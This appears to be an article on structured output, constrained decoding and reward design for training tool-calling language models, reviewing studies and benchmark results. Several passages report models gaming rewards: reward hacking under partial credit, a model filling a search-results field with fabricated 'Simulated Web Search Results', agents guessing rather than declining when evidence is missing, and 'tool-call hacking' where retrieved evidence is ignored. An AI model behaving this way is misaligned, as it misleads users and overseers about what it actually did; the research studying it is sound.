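In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), Ray measured how enforcing a schema affects the accuracy of small models. The main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 synthetic problems: two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, Boolean logic and a simplified tool-call task. Each model answered every problem in five output modes, for a total of 15,000 generations. The main comparison is between two of these modes, with about 3,000 generations each. The prompt asked for JSON in both modes, but in the second the decoder also enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

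| Share of outputs | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in a valid object or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall in correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0% overstates the practical loss. Many of the lost answers had been inside malformed objects, so a program that accepts only valid objects would have received almost as many correct answers with the schema as without it. The schema's larger effect was to make errors harder to detect. Without it, 38.5% of outputs were malformed, and a program could have detected these and asked again. With it, almost every wrong answer came in a valid object, and the share of valid outputs that were correct fell from 20% to 11%.

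The average also combines gains and losses. On object tracking, where nearly all outputs were valid even without the schema, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5%. On Boolean logic, usable correct answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%, because the model had often put the right value in a malformed object. One of the three models, SmolLM2, was more accurate with the schema.

Ray's calendar test isolates the effect of schema enforcement on content, because all outputs were valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when the decoder enforced the schema. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the three models, received 200 meeting requests in each mode, and a checker compared the tool, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic with the expected values. The model made 183 correct calls (91.5%) with prompting but only 96 (48.0%) with enforcement. All 104 incorrect calls under enforcement had the wrong duration, which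 was the only error in 102 of them. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but booked 180 minutes.

This result is striking, but it comes from one small model and requests from a template that spelled out every value. The errors were concentrated in duration, the only argument that wasn't a string, which suggests trouble with numbers in this combination of model, schema and decoding software more than a general loss of understanding. Ray didn't repeat the calendar test on another model or engine. In the main experiment, SmolLM2's accuracy under the schema differed between the two engines, while the two Qwen models gave similar results on both. The loss extends a little beyond the smallest models, since the answer-only schema lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 15.3 points.

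Ray proposes to "reason free, constrain late", meaning that the model solves the problem in ordinary text and the system then puts the answer into the required format. In a smaller study with four models and 20 examples per kind of task, this gave 40.7% correct answers, all in valid objects, compared with 36.5% for a schema with a field for reasoning before the answer and 26.8% for the answer-only schema. Ray also reports 91.5% for late formatting on the calendar task, but the software only rewrote the calls from the prompt-only mode, so the score could not have differed from that mode's.

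### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Asking a model to follow a format may make it less accurate, even if the decoder blocks no tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder. They tested six open-weight models and four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems, and scored the answer even when the format was broken. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

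Verma found nearly the reverse on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points in three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference in task probably explains part of the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and asking for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on Verma's school problems but lowered it by about 9 on the competition problems that Lee and colleagues used. Harder problems need more working, and a format can leave less room for it.

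Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format. Writing a free answer first and reformatting it in a second step significantly improved results in 42 of them and worsened results in 2. Three newer closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, performed as well or nearly as well when asked for a format, so structured output doesn't inherently reduce performance. Enforcing the format during decoding could still hurt these models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, often because it filled the answer field with a placeholder.

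Lee and colleagues state that their conclusions do not cover function calling. Their formats affect only how an answer looks, while a tool schema also limits which answers are possible.

### What a schema adds to tool calls

If a constraint repairs malformed calls and leaves the others unchanged, accuracy rises by (1 − v)·q, where v is the share of calls that were valid before and q is the share of repaired calls that are correct. The gain is zero when every call was already valid.

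Verma tested this on BFCL v4 with simple requests for one call. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, tested it with Dream-7B, a diffusion model, which fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the reference calls for BFCL and with the expected values for Ray's calendar.

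| Model and test | Valid before | Accuracy before | Accuracy with constraint | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL v4 | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | – |
| Mistral-7B, BFCL v4 | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL v4 | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Dream-7B, BFCL live requests, JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 57% |
| Dream-7B, BFCL live requests, Python notation | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% | 74% |
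| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ray's calendar | 100% | 91.5% | 48.0% | – |

For Llama and Mistral, the schema had no invalid calls to fix, and accuracy did not change. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose about a third as much as validity. Ray's calendar result is an exception, because the constraint damaged calls that would have been valid without it. A developer therefore can't assume that a constraint is harmless just because the model rarely makes invalid calls without it.

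The values of q also indicate that Qwen3-8B's malformed calls tended to have worse content than its valid ones. Before the constraint, 62% of its valid calls were correct, compared with 35% of its repaired calls. In Python notation, Dream's repaired calls were correct more often than its valid ones (74% against 62%), so it often produced the right call but in the wrong format. These are rough estimates, especially for Dream, because Dang and Ermon's method also changes the order in which the model fills in its tokens. With the constraint but without the new order, accuracy in Python notation was 61.5%, still far above 22.4%.

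A schema can also prevent a wrong choice if it excludes that choice by name. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and a single tool that ran tests. On 22 of the problems, the model instead tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A strict schema eliminated these calls and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61.

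### Constraints and the decision to call

Restricting a model to a list of permitted tool names helps less when no tool fits. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. Every request came with ten tools, and the model could answer only with one of their names or "None", so it could still decline to choose a tool.

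Constraints usually also fix where an answer ends, which may leave a model too little room for an explanation. Lee therefore compared free answers of up to 256 tokens with answers cut off after the first line, then added the list of permitted names to the shorter version. The smallest model's share of correct abstentions changed as follows.

| Change, in percentage points | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
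| Stopping after the first line | −6.0 | −20.0 |
| Adding the list of permitted names | −23.5 | +19.5 |
| Both together | −29.5 | −0.5 |

A simple before-and-after test in Korean would have found almost no effect and missed two large ones. Across the three models and two languages, the combined effect on abstention was clearly negative in four of six cases and clearly positive in none. The models got better at choosing the right tool when one was available in all six cases, by 10 to 63 points, though most of the gain for the largest model came from the shorter answer. A developer who tests only requests that need a tool will therefore see these gains but miss the losses in abstention.

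The improvements in abstention seem to come mostly from fixing unreadable answers. Of the 698 abstentions that the list of names corrected, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

A schema can also prevent tool use altogether when a developer means it only for the model's final reply. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several models in a commercial system stopped calling tools but still returned valid JSON. They traced the cause in one widely used serving program. The reply schema allowed only JSON from the first token, but the marker that opens a tool call in Qwen models begins with an angle bracket, which therefore had zero probability. Some models filled the required fields with empty lists, and one wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" where the findings of a search belonged, both of which pass a schema check. Li and colleagues propose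 a solution similar to Ray's, in which the model finishes its tool calls first and the schema applies only to the final reply.

### Parsers that discard correct calls

Format checks also fail some correct calls, because a parser recognises a call only in the format it expects. The previous section described models whose BFCL scores rose by 11 to 25 points under a more lenient reading. Wang and Sang found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It scored 0.00 on BFCL's simple Python requests when served with the settings that Qwen's general documentation suggests, and 0.96 with a prompt template and parser made for this model.

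Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, but replacing both recovered 196. When Wang and Sang searched 100 of the original responses for JSON, they found 97 calls that fitted the schema, and 92 of these passed BFCL's checker. If agreement with the reference counts as success, at least 92 of the 100 responses contained correct calls but had been marked as failures.

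In such cases, the server reports no error and returns a normal response with an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had not called a tool. The fault can also hide differences between models. On programming tasks, the mismatched parser found no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models, although the number of responses that seemed to contain a call rose from 0 out of 100 for the smallest model to 80 out of 100 for the largest.

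As with the Tajik model, unreadable calls can pass for correct abstentions. For this reason, Verma excluded from the BFCL test a fourth model family that appeared to get 10.5% of calls right and to abstain correctly 97.5% of the time.

In RL, a lost call also means that the model never sees the tool's result. Wang and Sang trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 150 steps, once with each parser. The tool ran 10 times with the mismatched parser and 16,844 times with a working one. But the model trained with the mismatched parser solved 430 of 542 held-out programming problems, and the other solved 427. In a second evaluation, where the models had to call the tool themselves, both scored 248. The number of calls that parsed and ran was clearly not a measure of what the model had learned, though one short run per parser doesn't show that the lost experience was worthless.

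### When format is informative

A call must be in a readable format to succeed, but whether a format is readable depends on the parser. The 92 good calls from Qwen2.5-Coder would have failed for a user of that server, even though the fault was in the settings. A developer can tell a settings fault from a model fault by running the failed outputs through a second, more lenient parser.

Early in training, format can be very informative. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and a reward of 1 for any properly formatted solution, whether or not it was correct. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did when rewarded for correct answers, and this phase produced about 85% of the total gain. The model barely improved over the next 100 steps. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics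 tests.

| Starting model | Before RL | Format reward only | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| A Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |

Rewarding format alone produced 91% of the available gain for the Qwen model, but only 59% and 44% for the others. Xin and colleagues think that RL mainly brings out abilities the models already had. If so, a format reward works when a model can solve the problem but presents the solution badly, as with Dream and Python notation. These results come from mathematics, though, where good format may be a better sign of a correct answer than it is of correct arguments in a tool call.

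Once every output passes the format check, a valid format no longer helps predict whether a call succeeded. If V is a valid output and S is success, P(V) = 1 implies P(S | V) = P(S). The format reward also drops out of the GRPO advantages, as in the first section's example. Training usually approaches this point gradually, while constrained decoding reaches it immediately. A developer who enforces a schema therefore needs another signal to train the model further and to find out whether its calls are correct.

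## Matching a reference call

A schema that allows any whole number as a duration accepts both a 30-minute meeting with Leo and a 180-minute one. Software can tell them apart by comparing the model's call with the reference call, which takes little more computation than a format check. Developers use this comparison to score benchmarks and to compute rewards in RL.

### How BFCL compares calls

A comparison of two calls as plain text would be too strict, since an extra space or a different order of arguments would count as an error. BFCL therefore parses the model's call into an *abstract syntax tree*, a data structure that records which function the call names and what value each argument has, without the layout. The stored answer gives a list of permitted values for every argument. For the meeting with Leo it could look like this:

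```
{
  "create_calendar_event": {
    "title":      ["Meeting with Leo", "Leo", "Call with Leo"],
    "date":       ["2026-12-08"],
    "start_time": ["15:00"],
    "duration":   [30],
    "attendee":   ["leo@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The checker then works through the call.

1. The function name must match.
2. Every required argument must be present, and the call may not contain an argument that the schema lacks.
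3. Each value must have the right type, so a duration of "30" in quotation marks fails.
4. Each value must be on the list. For text, the comparison ignores capital letters, spaces and some punctuation.

If a request needs several parallel calls, the model may write them in any order. Calls with any of the three errors that no general schema could exclude (a start at 03:00, a duration of 180 minutes and the other Leo's address) fail at step 4.

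The checker never runs a tool, so it needs no calendar, account or simulated office, and Patil and colleagues could apply it to thousands of functions. Reference matching also suits RL, which requires scoring many outputs. ToolRL's training run produced 240,000 outputs to score, with four outputs for each of 4,000 requests in each of 15 passes over the data.

The method assumes that the stored answers are correct and complete. Listing every correct value is easy for an argument such as a duration but impossible for one such as a title. The training rewards discussed below depend even more on completeness, because they compare each argument with a single stored value.

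### ToolRL's partial credit

BFCL's checker passes or fails a call as a whole, whereas ToolRL's reward measures how much of the reference the call reproduces. Software pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest total, and adds three scores:

r_name = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

r_param = Σ |K_G ∩ K_P| / |K_G ∪ K_P|

r_value = the number of reference arguments whose value the model reproduces exactly

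N_G and N_P are the sets of tool names in the reference and in the model's output. K_G and K_P are the sets of argument names in a pair of calls, and the sum runs over the reference calls. The highest possible total is

S_max = 1 + (number of reference calls) + (number of arguments in them).

Qian and colleagues rescale the total to run from −3 to 3 and add the format reward:

R = R_format + 6 · (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S_max − 3

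Suppose the model's call for the meeting with Leo is correct except that it sets the duration to 180, so it books a meeting of the wrong length. With one reference call and five arguments, S_max is 7. The call earns 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 4 for the values, for a total of 6. The correctness reward is therefore 6 · 6/7 − 3 = 2.14, and adding the format reward brings the total to 3.14 out of 4.

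A call with the right duration and the title "Leo, 30 min" also gets 3.14, although it books exactly what the user wanted. Every argument has the same weight, however serious an error in it would be. An error also lowers the score less when the tool has more arguments. For a single call with k arguments, one wrong value lowers the score by 6/(k + 2) points, which is 1.5 for a tool with two arguments and 0.5 for a tool with ten.

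In GRPO, the effect of a score of 3.14 depends on the other outputs in the group. The table gives the advantage of the 180-minute call in three groups of four well-formed calls. In these groups, calls with two wrong values book 180 minutes and invite the wrong Leo, and those with three also start at 03:00.

| The other three calls | Advantage with ToolRL's reward | Advantage with an all-or-nothing reward |
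|---|---|---|
| Three perfect calls | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| One perfect, one with two wrong values, one with three | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| Two with two wrong values, one with three | +1.41 | 0 |

Both rewards discourage the wrong 180-minute booking equally when the other calls in its group are perfect, but ToolRL's reward makes it more likely when the other calls are worse. That can help, because the update also favours the right date, time and attendee, and a model that gets those right more often is more likely to make a perfect call later. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from the group of worse calls. But ToolRL's reward also encourages the wrong booking in the middle group, even though that group contains a perfect call to learn from.

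### The dispute over partial credit

Qian and colleagues compared their detailed reward with three coarser versions. The coarsest gives credit for correctness only if the model's whole set of calls matches the reference. All three models they trained did better with the detailed reward.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. They trained their Tool-N1 models with a binary reward, which is 1 if the output has the required format and the call matches the reference in its name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with two versions that gave wrong calls partial credit. One gave 0.2 for correct format, and the other also gave 0.2 for the right tool name. They found that both versions did worse, and attribute this to reward hacking.

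In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give partial credit only if the call uses the right tool. The right tool earns 0.4, the exact set of argument names adds 0.3, and getting all the values right as well adds another 0.3. The reward also includes a small format term. They object to ToolRL's reward on the grounds that arguments mean nothing if the tool is wrong. Under ToolRL's published formula, a call to a tool named `delete_calendar_event` with the meeting's five arguments would match 6 of 7 points, as many as the 180-minute booking.

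| Reward study | Model | Training requests | BFCL score with partial credit | BFCL score with all-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4,000 | 46.2% | 36.7% |
| ToolRL | Qwen2.5-3B | 4,000 | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| ToolRL | Llama-3.2-3B | 4,000 | 44.1% | 36.0% |
| Tool-N1 | Qwen2.5-7B | About 70,000 | 83.7% (format), 82.6% (format and tool name) | 84.8% |
| MATCH | Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 | 57.7% (ToolRL's reward), 59.6% (MATCH's reward) | 53.9% |

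The Tool-N1 scores are so much higher because they cover only single-turn calls, while the others include multi-turn conversations and abstention.

These experiments compare different rewards, so both sets of results could be right. Zhang and colleagues didn't test credit for arguments, which makes up most of ToolRL's reward. Even the coarsest reward that Qian and colleagues tested adds a point for format, so it isn't strictly binary and is closer to the format-credit variant that Zhang and colleagues also found inferior.

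The models also started at different levels. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 16% of the calls written by BFCL's authors right, Llama-3.2-3B 17% and Qwen2.5-3B 43%. If the training requests were all about that hard, a group of four outputs would have contained at least one perfect call 50%, 54% and 89% of the time, respectively. With an all-or-nothing reward, the two weaker models would have learned nothing about correctness from about half of their groups. Those two models gained 8 to 9 points from partial credit, while Qwen2.5-3B gained less than 2. Zhang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that, in their own measurements, already got 68% to 77% of BFCL's single-turn tests right. At that level, nearly every group of four would contain a perfect call.

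This explanation doesn't fit all the results. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model with ToolRL's 4,000 requests. ToolRL's reward scored higher overall (57.0% to 53.9%) and on the author-written calls (85.2% to 77.5%), but the two tied at 73.4% on BFCL's "live" requests, which come from users. MATCH reports the same figures for the binary reward as *ToolSample* in every category, so its results are not a second confirmation.

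Results differ even more between laboratories. In a smaller experiment with 5,518 requests, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.2% on the author-written calls with the binary reward, 11 points more than Feng and colleagues got with the same reward and base model. Even the untrained model scored 42.0% overall in one laboratory and 47.7% in another. The examples, prompt and training settings apparently affect these scores more than the choice between partial and binary credit. Partial credit looks worthwhile for a model that seldom writes a perfect call, but the evidence is mixed for a 7-billion-parameter model.

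It is also unclear which feature of MATCH's reward helps. Feng and colleagues say they kept ToolRL's definitions, yet they describe credit for argument names as conditional on the right tool, so ToolRL may have rewarded wrong tools less than its formula implies. MATCH's reward is also stricter about values. It gives 0.7 both to the 180-minute call and to a call with three wrong values, so in all three groups in the earlier table it would produce the same advantages as an all-or-nothing reward. The improvement from 57.7% to 59.6% could come from this strictness or from the condition on the tool name. It is also not much larger than the spread in ToolRL's score for this model, which is 57.0%, 57.7% or 58.4% depending on who trained it.

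Another test supports partial credit more clearly. Liu and colleagues switched off parts of their reward and measured accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues. These runs also used their method for selecting training requests near the model's current ability.

| What earns credit | API-Bank accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tool name | 64.2% |
| The tool name and argument names | 69.5% |
| The tool name, argument names and values | 72.2% |
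| Only a complete match | 64.8% |

A reward that ignored the argument values did better than one that required all of them to be correct. On this data, frequent feedback on part of the call helped more than rare feedback on the whole call.

### What the average scores conceal

ToolRL's advantage in the overall BFCL score comes from different abilities in different models. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the coarsest reward instead of the detailed one lowered its accuracy on author-written calls only from 78% to 76%, but lowered its abstention rate from 56% to 12%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same change left the abstention rate at 62% and lowered accuracy on those calls from 74% to 52%.

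The drop in abstention may have little to do with partial credit, since almost any change to the reward seems to have lowered it. Qian and colleagues tried eight alternative rewards on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including bonuses for longer reasoning and different weights for format. Abstention was about 25% or lower with seven of the eight.

ToolRL's formula needs a special rule for abstention because r_name is 0 divided by 0 when the reference contains no call and the model makes none. Liu and colleagues removed such examples from their RL updates, and their model still abstained on 80% of BFCL's irrelevant requests.

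Partial scores can also make a model's calls look better than they are. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with partial credit on ToolRL's requests. On held-out requests, the model scored 97.7% for tool names, 95.6% for argument names and 76.9% for values, but only 63.4% of its answers were right in every field, which is what a user needs. When they changed how GRPO scales the combined reward, the tool-name score fell to 95.1% while the share of completely correct answers rose to 67.6%. The test set had only 80 requests, so the rise amounts to about three answers, but it shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

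A higher reward during training doesn't guarantee better calls on new requests. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO, with and without first running SFT on 400 examples. The version with SFT earned higher rewards in training, probably because the SFT examples resembled the RL requests, but it scored 46.4% on BFCL, compared with 53.0% for the version without SFT.

### Correct calls that don't match

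Some false fails are easy to prevent. Tool-N1's software compares parsed calls, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. MATCH's software converts values to a standard form before comparing them. Neither step helps with an argument such as a title, for which dozens of wordings would be acceptable.

The order of the calls causes more trouble. Suppose the model looks up Leo's address and then checks the calendar for conflicts, while the reference does the reverse. ToolRL and Tool-N1 split longer conversations into single steps, giving the model the reference's earlier calls as context and scoring its next call. At the first step, the model's contacts lookup shares nothing with the reference's calendar check, so ToolRL gives it a reward of −2, the lowest score for a well-formed output. At the second step, the model continues from the reference's call instead of its own, so training never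 runs the model's order, which would have worked.

A more flexible comparison can introduce false passes. When a step contains several calls, ToolRL's pairing ignores their order, but its published formula doesn't penalize an extra call to the same tool, and neither does MATCH's. A model that creates two events, one with each Leo, would get full marks under both rewards but zero under Tool-N1's exact match.

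There is often more than one way to do the task. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step requests, notes that a request may have several valid sequences of calls, and its annotators stored the shortest. They also deleted tool responses that would have made a later argument ambiguous. For the meeting, that would mean removing one Leo from the contacts. The reference then becomes the only right answer, but the benchmark loses cases in which a model should ask the user.

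Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, collected examples from the multi-turn part of BFCL version 4, where simulated software executes the calls and the checker also compares the resulting state with the state that the reference calls produce. The following three answers failed, but Bhat and colleagues consider them all correct.

| Request | Reference | Model's calls |
|---|---|---|
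| Price and book a flight from Los Angeles to New York | Get the price from LAX to JFK, book | Look up both airport codes, get the price, log in, book |
| Find files with "draft" in a folder | Search the folder | List the files, open the folder, search there |
| Find a recent support ticket | Fetch ticket 1 | Fetch all of the user's tickets |

The lookups are reasonable because the user named cities and the tool needs airport codes. The other differences are more debatable. The user had already supplied an access token, so the login may have been unnecessary. Opening the folder leaves the simulated computer in a different directory, which could change the result of the next request. Whether an answer is a false fail can therefore depend on what the user asks next.

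### Errors in the references

A wrong reference does more damage in training than in a benchmark. Suppose the stored call has the other Leo's address, and three of four outputs have the right one. With either ToolRL's reward or a binary one, the incorrect call gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct call gets −0.58.

Such errors are likely because language models wrote much of the training data. Zhang and colleagues took most of their requests from xLAM, a synthetic dataset of 60,000 single-turn examples, and others from ToolACE. They discarded examples that didn't parse or that called a tool that wasn't on the list of available tools, which reduced the 10,500 single-turn examples from ToolACE to 8,183. This filter checks only the references' format, so a valid reference with the wrong duration would pass.

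A stronger model can check reference calls for errors in content. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes software that sends each tool-calling request to a suitable model, used this method on ConFETTI, a benchmark with 506 entries from multi-turn conversations. GPT-5 received the conversation, the tool descriptions and the stored call, and flagged references it judged wrong. A human reviewer then accepted the proposed correction, rejected it or set the entry aside for manual editing, and a second round re-examined the edited entries. The reviewer can catch mistaken corrections but never sees the wrong references that GPT-5 fails to flag, so models that make the same mistakes will still be rewarded.

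*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest check of this kind for BFCL. Three experts read the full record of 200 BFCL version 4 tasks attempted by one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and decided whether each had succeeded. They disagreed with the benchmark's grading on 40 tasks (20%).

That figure covers more than wrong references. Vaghasiya and colleagues also describe failures caused by punctuation, by parts of the simulated state unrelated to the task, and by tasks ending before the model could correct a mistake. Of the 50 multi-turn tasks they examined more closely, 25 had failed, 20 of them because the final state differed from the expected one. Some of these were real failures, in which the model had left out a required action. The audit doesn't count failures by cause, so we can't tell from it how many of BFCL's references are wrong.

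It also doesn't divide the 40 BFCL disagreements into false passes and false fails, so by the formula in the first section, the model's true success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from 20 points below its BFCL score to 20 points above. The 20% disagreement rate applies only to this model's answers.

There is some reason to be cautious about the experts' verdicts. The audit's lead authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper also introduces a competing benchmark, for which they report 95.5% agreement with human judgement. *Forethought* shares several authors with the audit and also reports a review by three experts that took about 89 hours, which suggests that both papers used the same review. The audit describes its experts as independent, but Bhat and colleagues expressly don't claim that theirs were independent of the system they were developing.

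The review in *Forethought* covered only answers that the benchmarks had marked as failed, so it could find false fails but no false passes. The corrections raised every system's score and changed a few rankings. Anthropic's smaller model Haiku 4.5, combined with the Forethought system, trailed the larger Opus 4.7 under automatic scoring but overtook it after the review. Bhat and colleagues still treat the automatic scores as their main result.

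## Matching the final answer

Comparing a model's tool calls with reference calls can reject a sensible sequence of calls that leads to the right result. Developers can avoid this by ignoring the calls and grading only the final answer. *VerlTool* (2025), a software framework for training models to use tools, does this for a model that answers questions with a search engine. The model receives +1 if its final answer matches the stored one and −1 otherwise. The number, content and order of its searches don't affect the reward.

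Training data for this reward are easy to create because each example needs only a question and a short answer. The method suits "When is my next meeting with Leo?" but not "Schedule a meeting with Leo", because the reply "Your meeting is booked" is right only if the calendar has changed. Even for questions, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

### How software compares answers

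*Exact match* requires the answer to equal the stored text, usually apart from capital letters and punctuation. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the stored answer, and R is the share of the stored answer's words that occur in the answer. A looser rule, which Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, used for most of their tests, accepts any answer that contains the correct one within its first twenty words. If the stored answer is "Tuesday at 15:00", the three rules give these results:

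| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Contains the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday at 15:00 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 15:00 on Tuesday | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Tuesday at 16:00 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Tuesday at 15:00 or 16:00 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |

F1 gives the same score to a correct answer in a different word order and to an answer with the wrong time, and it gives a higher score to an answer that includes both the correct time and the wrong one.

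A language model acting as a judge can recognise a paraphrase. In *PoU*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored several search agents on seven sets of questions, using both F1 and a judge. The judge's scores were always higher than the F1 scores, by about 22 points for their own agent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On three sets, their agent scored below a competitor on F1 but above it with the judge. Some of the difference is surely due to paraphrases that F1 marks down, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

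### Correct answers from poor tool use

A model can give a correct answer from memory without consulting a tool, make a wrong call and be right by luck, or call the right sources and ignore what they return. All three answers are equally good for a user who only wanted the fact, but they are false passes if the developer treats the score as a measure of tool use, or if the user needs an answer based on current records. Rewarding these answers in training also reinforces habits that will fail on other questions.

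*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) reports that search agents trained only on the final answer sometimes didn't search when a question required outside information. Others repeated the same query or made calls that failed. Runs with these faults found less of the relevant evidence and produced fewer correct answers. But the reward penalises skipping the search only when the model's memory is wrong.

Researchers can estimate how much memory contributes to a model's score by running the same test with the tools switched off, as Schick and colleagues did with Toolformer. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that several strong search agents still answered a notable share of questions without tools, so their final scores overstated how well they search. The REDSearcher agent scored lowest without tools and improved substantially with them. This comparison doesn't show where a particular answer came from,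 since a model may look up a fact it could have recalled.

A model is most likely to match the correct answer by luck when few answers are possible. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop can refund an order, and the correct answer is "No". A model that looks up someone else's order will still pass an answer check if that order is also ineligible.

Answer matching also discourages a model from reporting that it found nothing. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a guess with probability p of matching has an expected reward of p, while declining to answer gets 0. Guessing is therefore better on average for any p above 0. If a wrong answer instead received a penalty of λ and declining still received 0, guessing would be better only when p > λ/(1 + λ), a threshold of one third when λ = 0.5.

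*EchoSpec* (2026) measured this effect with Search-R1, a method that trains a model by RL to use a search engine. The paper tested models on questions whose main evidence had been deleted from the searchable documents. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs. Deleting the evidence made all the models tested only 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to decline.

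### TRICE's ranking of answers

In 2023, Qiao and colleagues introduced TRICE ("Tool leaRning wIth exeCution fEedback"), a method meant to teach a model to use tools only when it needs them. The reward depends on whether the answer was correct and whether the response used a tool when the reference response did. Despite the method's name, the reward doesn't depend on whether a call ran or what it returned.

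1. The untrained model answers every question without tools. If it is right, the reference response is the plain answer. If it is wrong, ChatGPT writes a tool call to serve as the reference.
2. SFT trains the model on these references.
3. For each question, Qiao and colleagues collect responses from four other models and rank them below the reference: correct with the same decision about tools, correct with the other decision, wrong with the same decision, and wrong with the other decision.
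4. Further training adds a penalty whenever the model gives a lower-ranked response a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-ranked one. It also keeps the SFT loss.

Although Qiao and colleagues call the last stage reinforcement learning, the model learns from a fixed set of other models' responses rather than its own attempts. The ranking puts correctness first, so on a question that calls for a tool, a lucky guess from memory ranks above a sensible tool call that leads to a wrong answer. A lucky guess in step 1 also affects the references, because one correct guess labels the question as needing no tool.

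The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a separate model trained for each task.

| Test and tool | SFT, never uses the tool | SFT, always uses the tool | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, calculator | 44.0 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| T-REx, question-answering system | 53.1 | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| MLQA, translator | 48.9 | 46.6 | 48.2 |
| Average of eight tests | 30.4 | 37.7 | 41.5 |

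Always using the tool lowered accuracy on T-REx by 11 points. Compared with SFT that always uses tools, TRICE raised the average across eight tests by 3.8 points for Alpaca, 3.7 for Vicuna (from 38.7% to 42.4%) and 2.9 for ChatGLM (from 29.8% to 32.7%).

The ranking stage explains only part of TRICE's improvement, because the SFT examples already mixed plain answers with tool calls. In Vicuna, SFT on this mixture produced a large part of the improvement but left the model too dependent on tools in most tasks. The ranking stage then reduced tool use and raised accuracy further.

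### Tool calls for show

TRICE's reward can detect a missing call but not a pointless one. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a medical model rewarded only for the outcome learned to retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess from memory. Ma and colleagues call such behaviour *tool-call hacking*, where the agent makes calls that look appropriate and collects the reward, but its answer doesn't depend on the results.

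Ma and colleagues studied DeepResearcher, an agent trained by RL to search the web and read pages, with rewards for correct format and a correct answer. They also trained a version with a third tool, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people, places and things. The table shows how these two agents, and a third trained with the team's own method, Proof-of-Use, divided their tool calls over 1,000 questions.

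| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Page reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | – | 11.6% |
| DeepResearcher with knowledge graph | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Proof-of-Use | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% |

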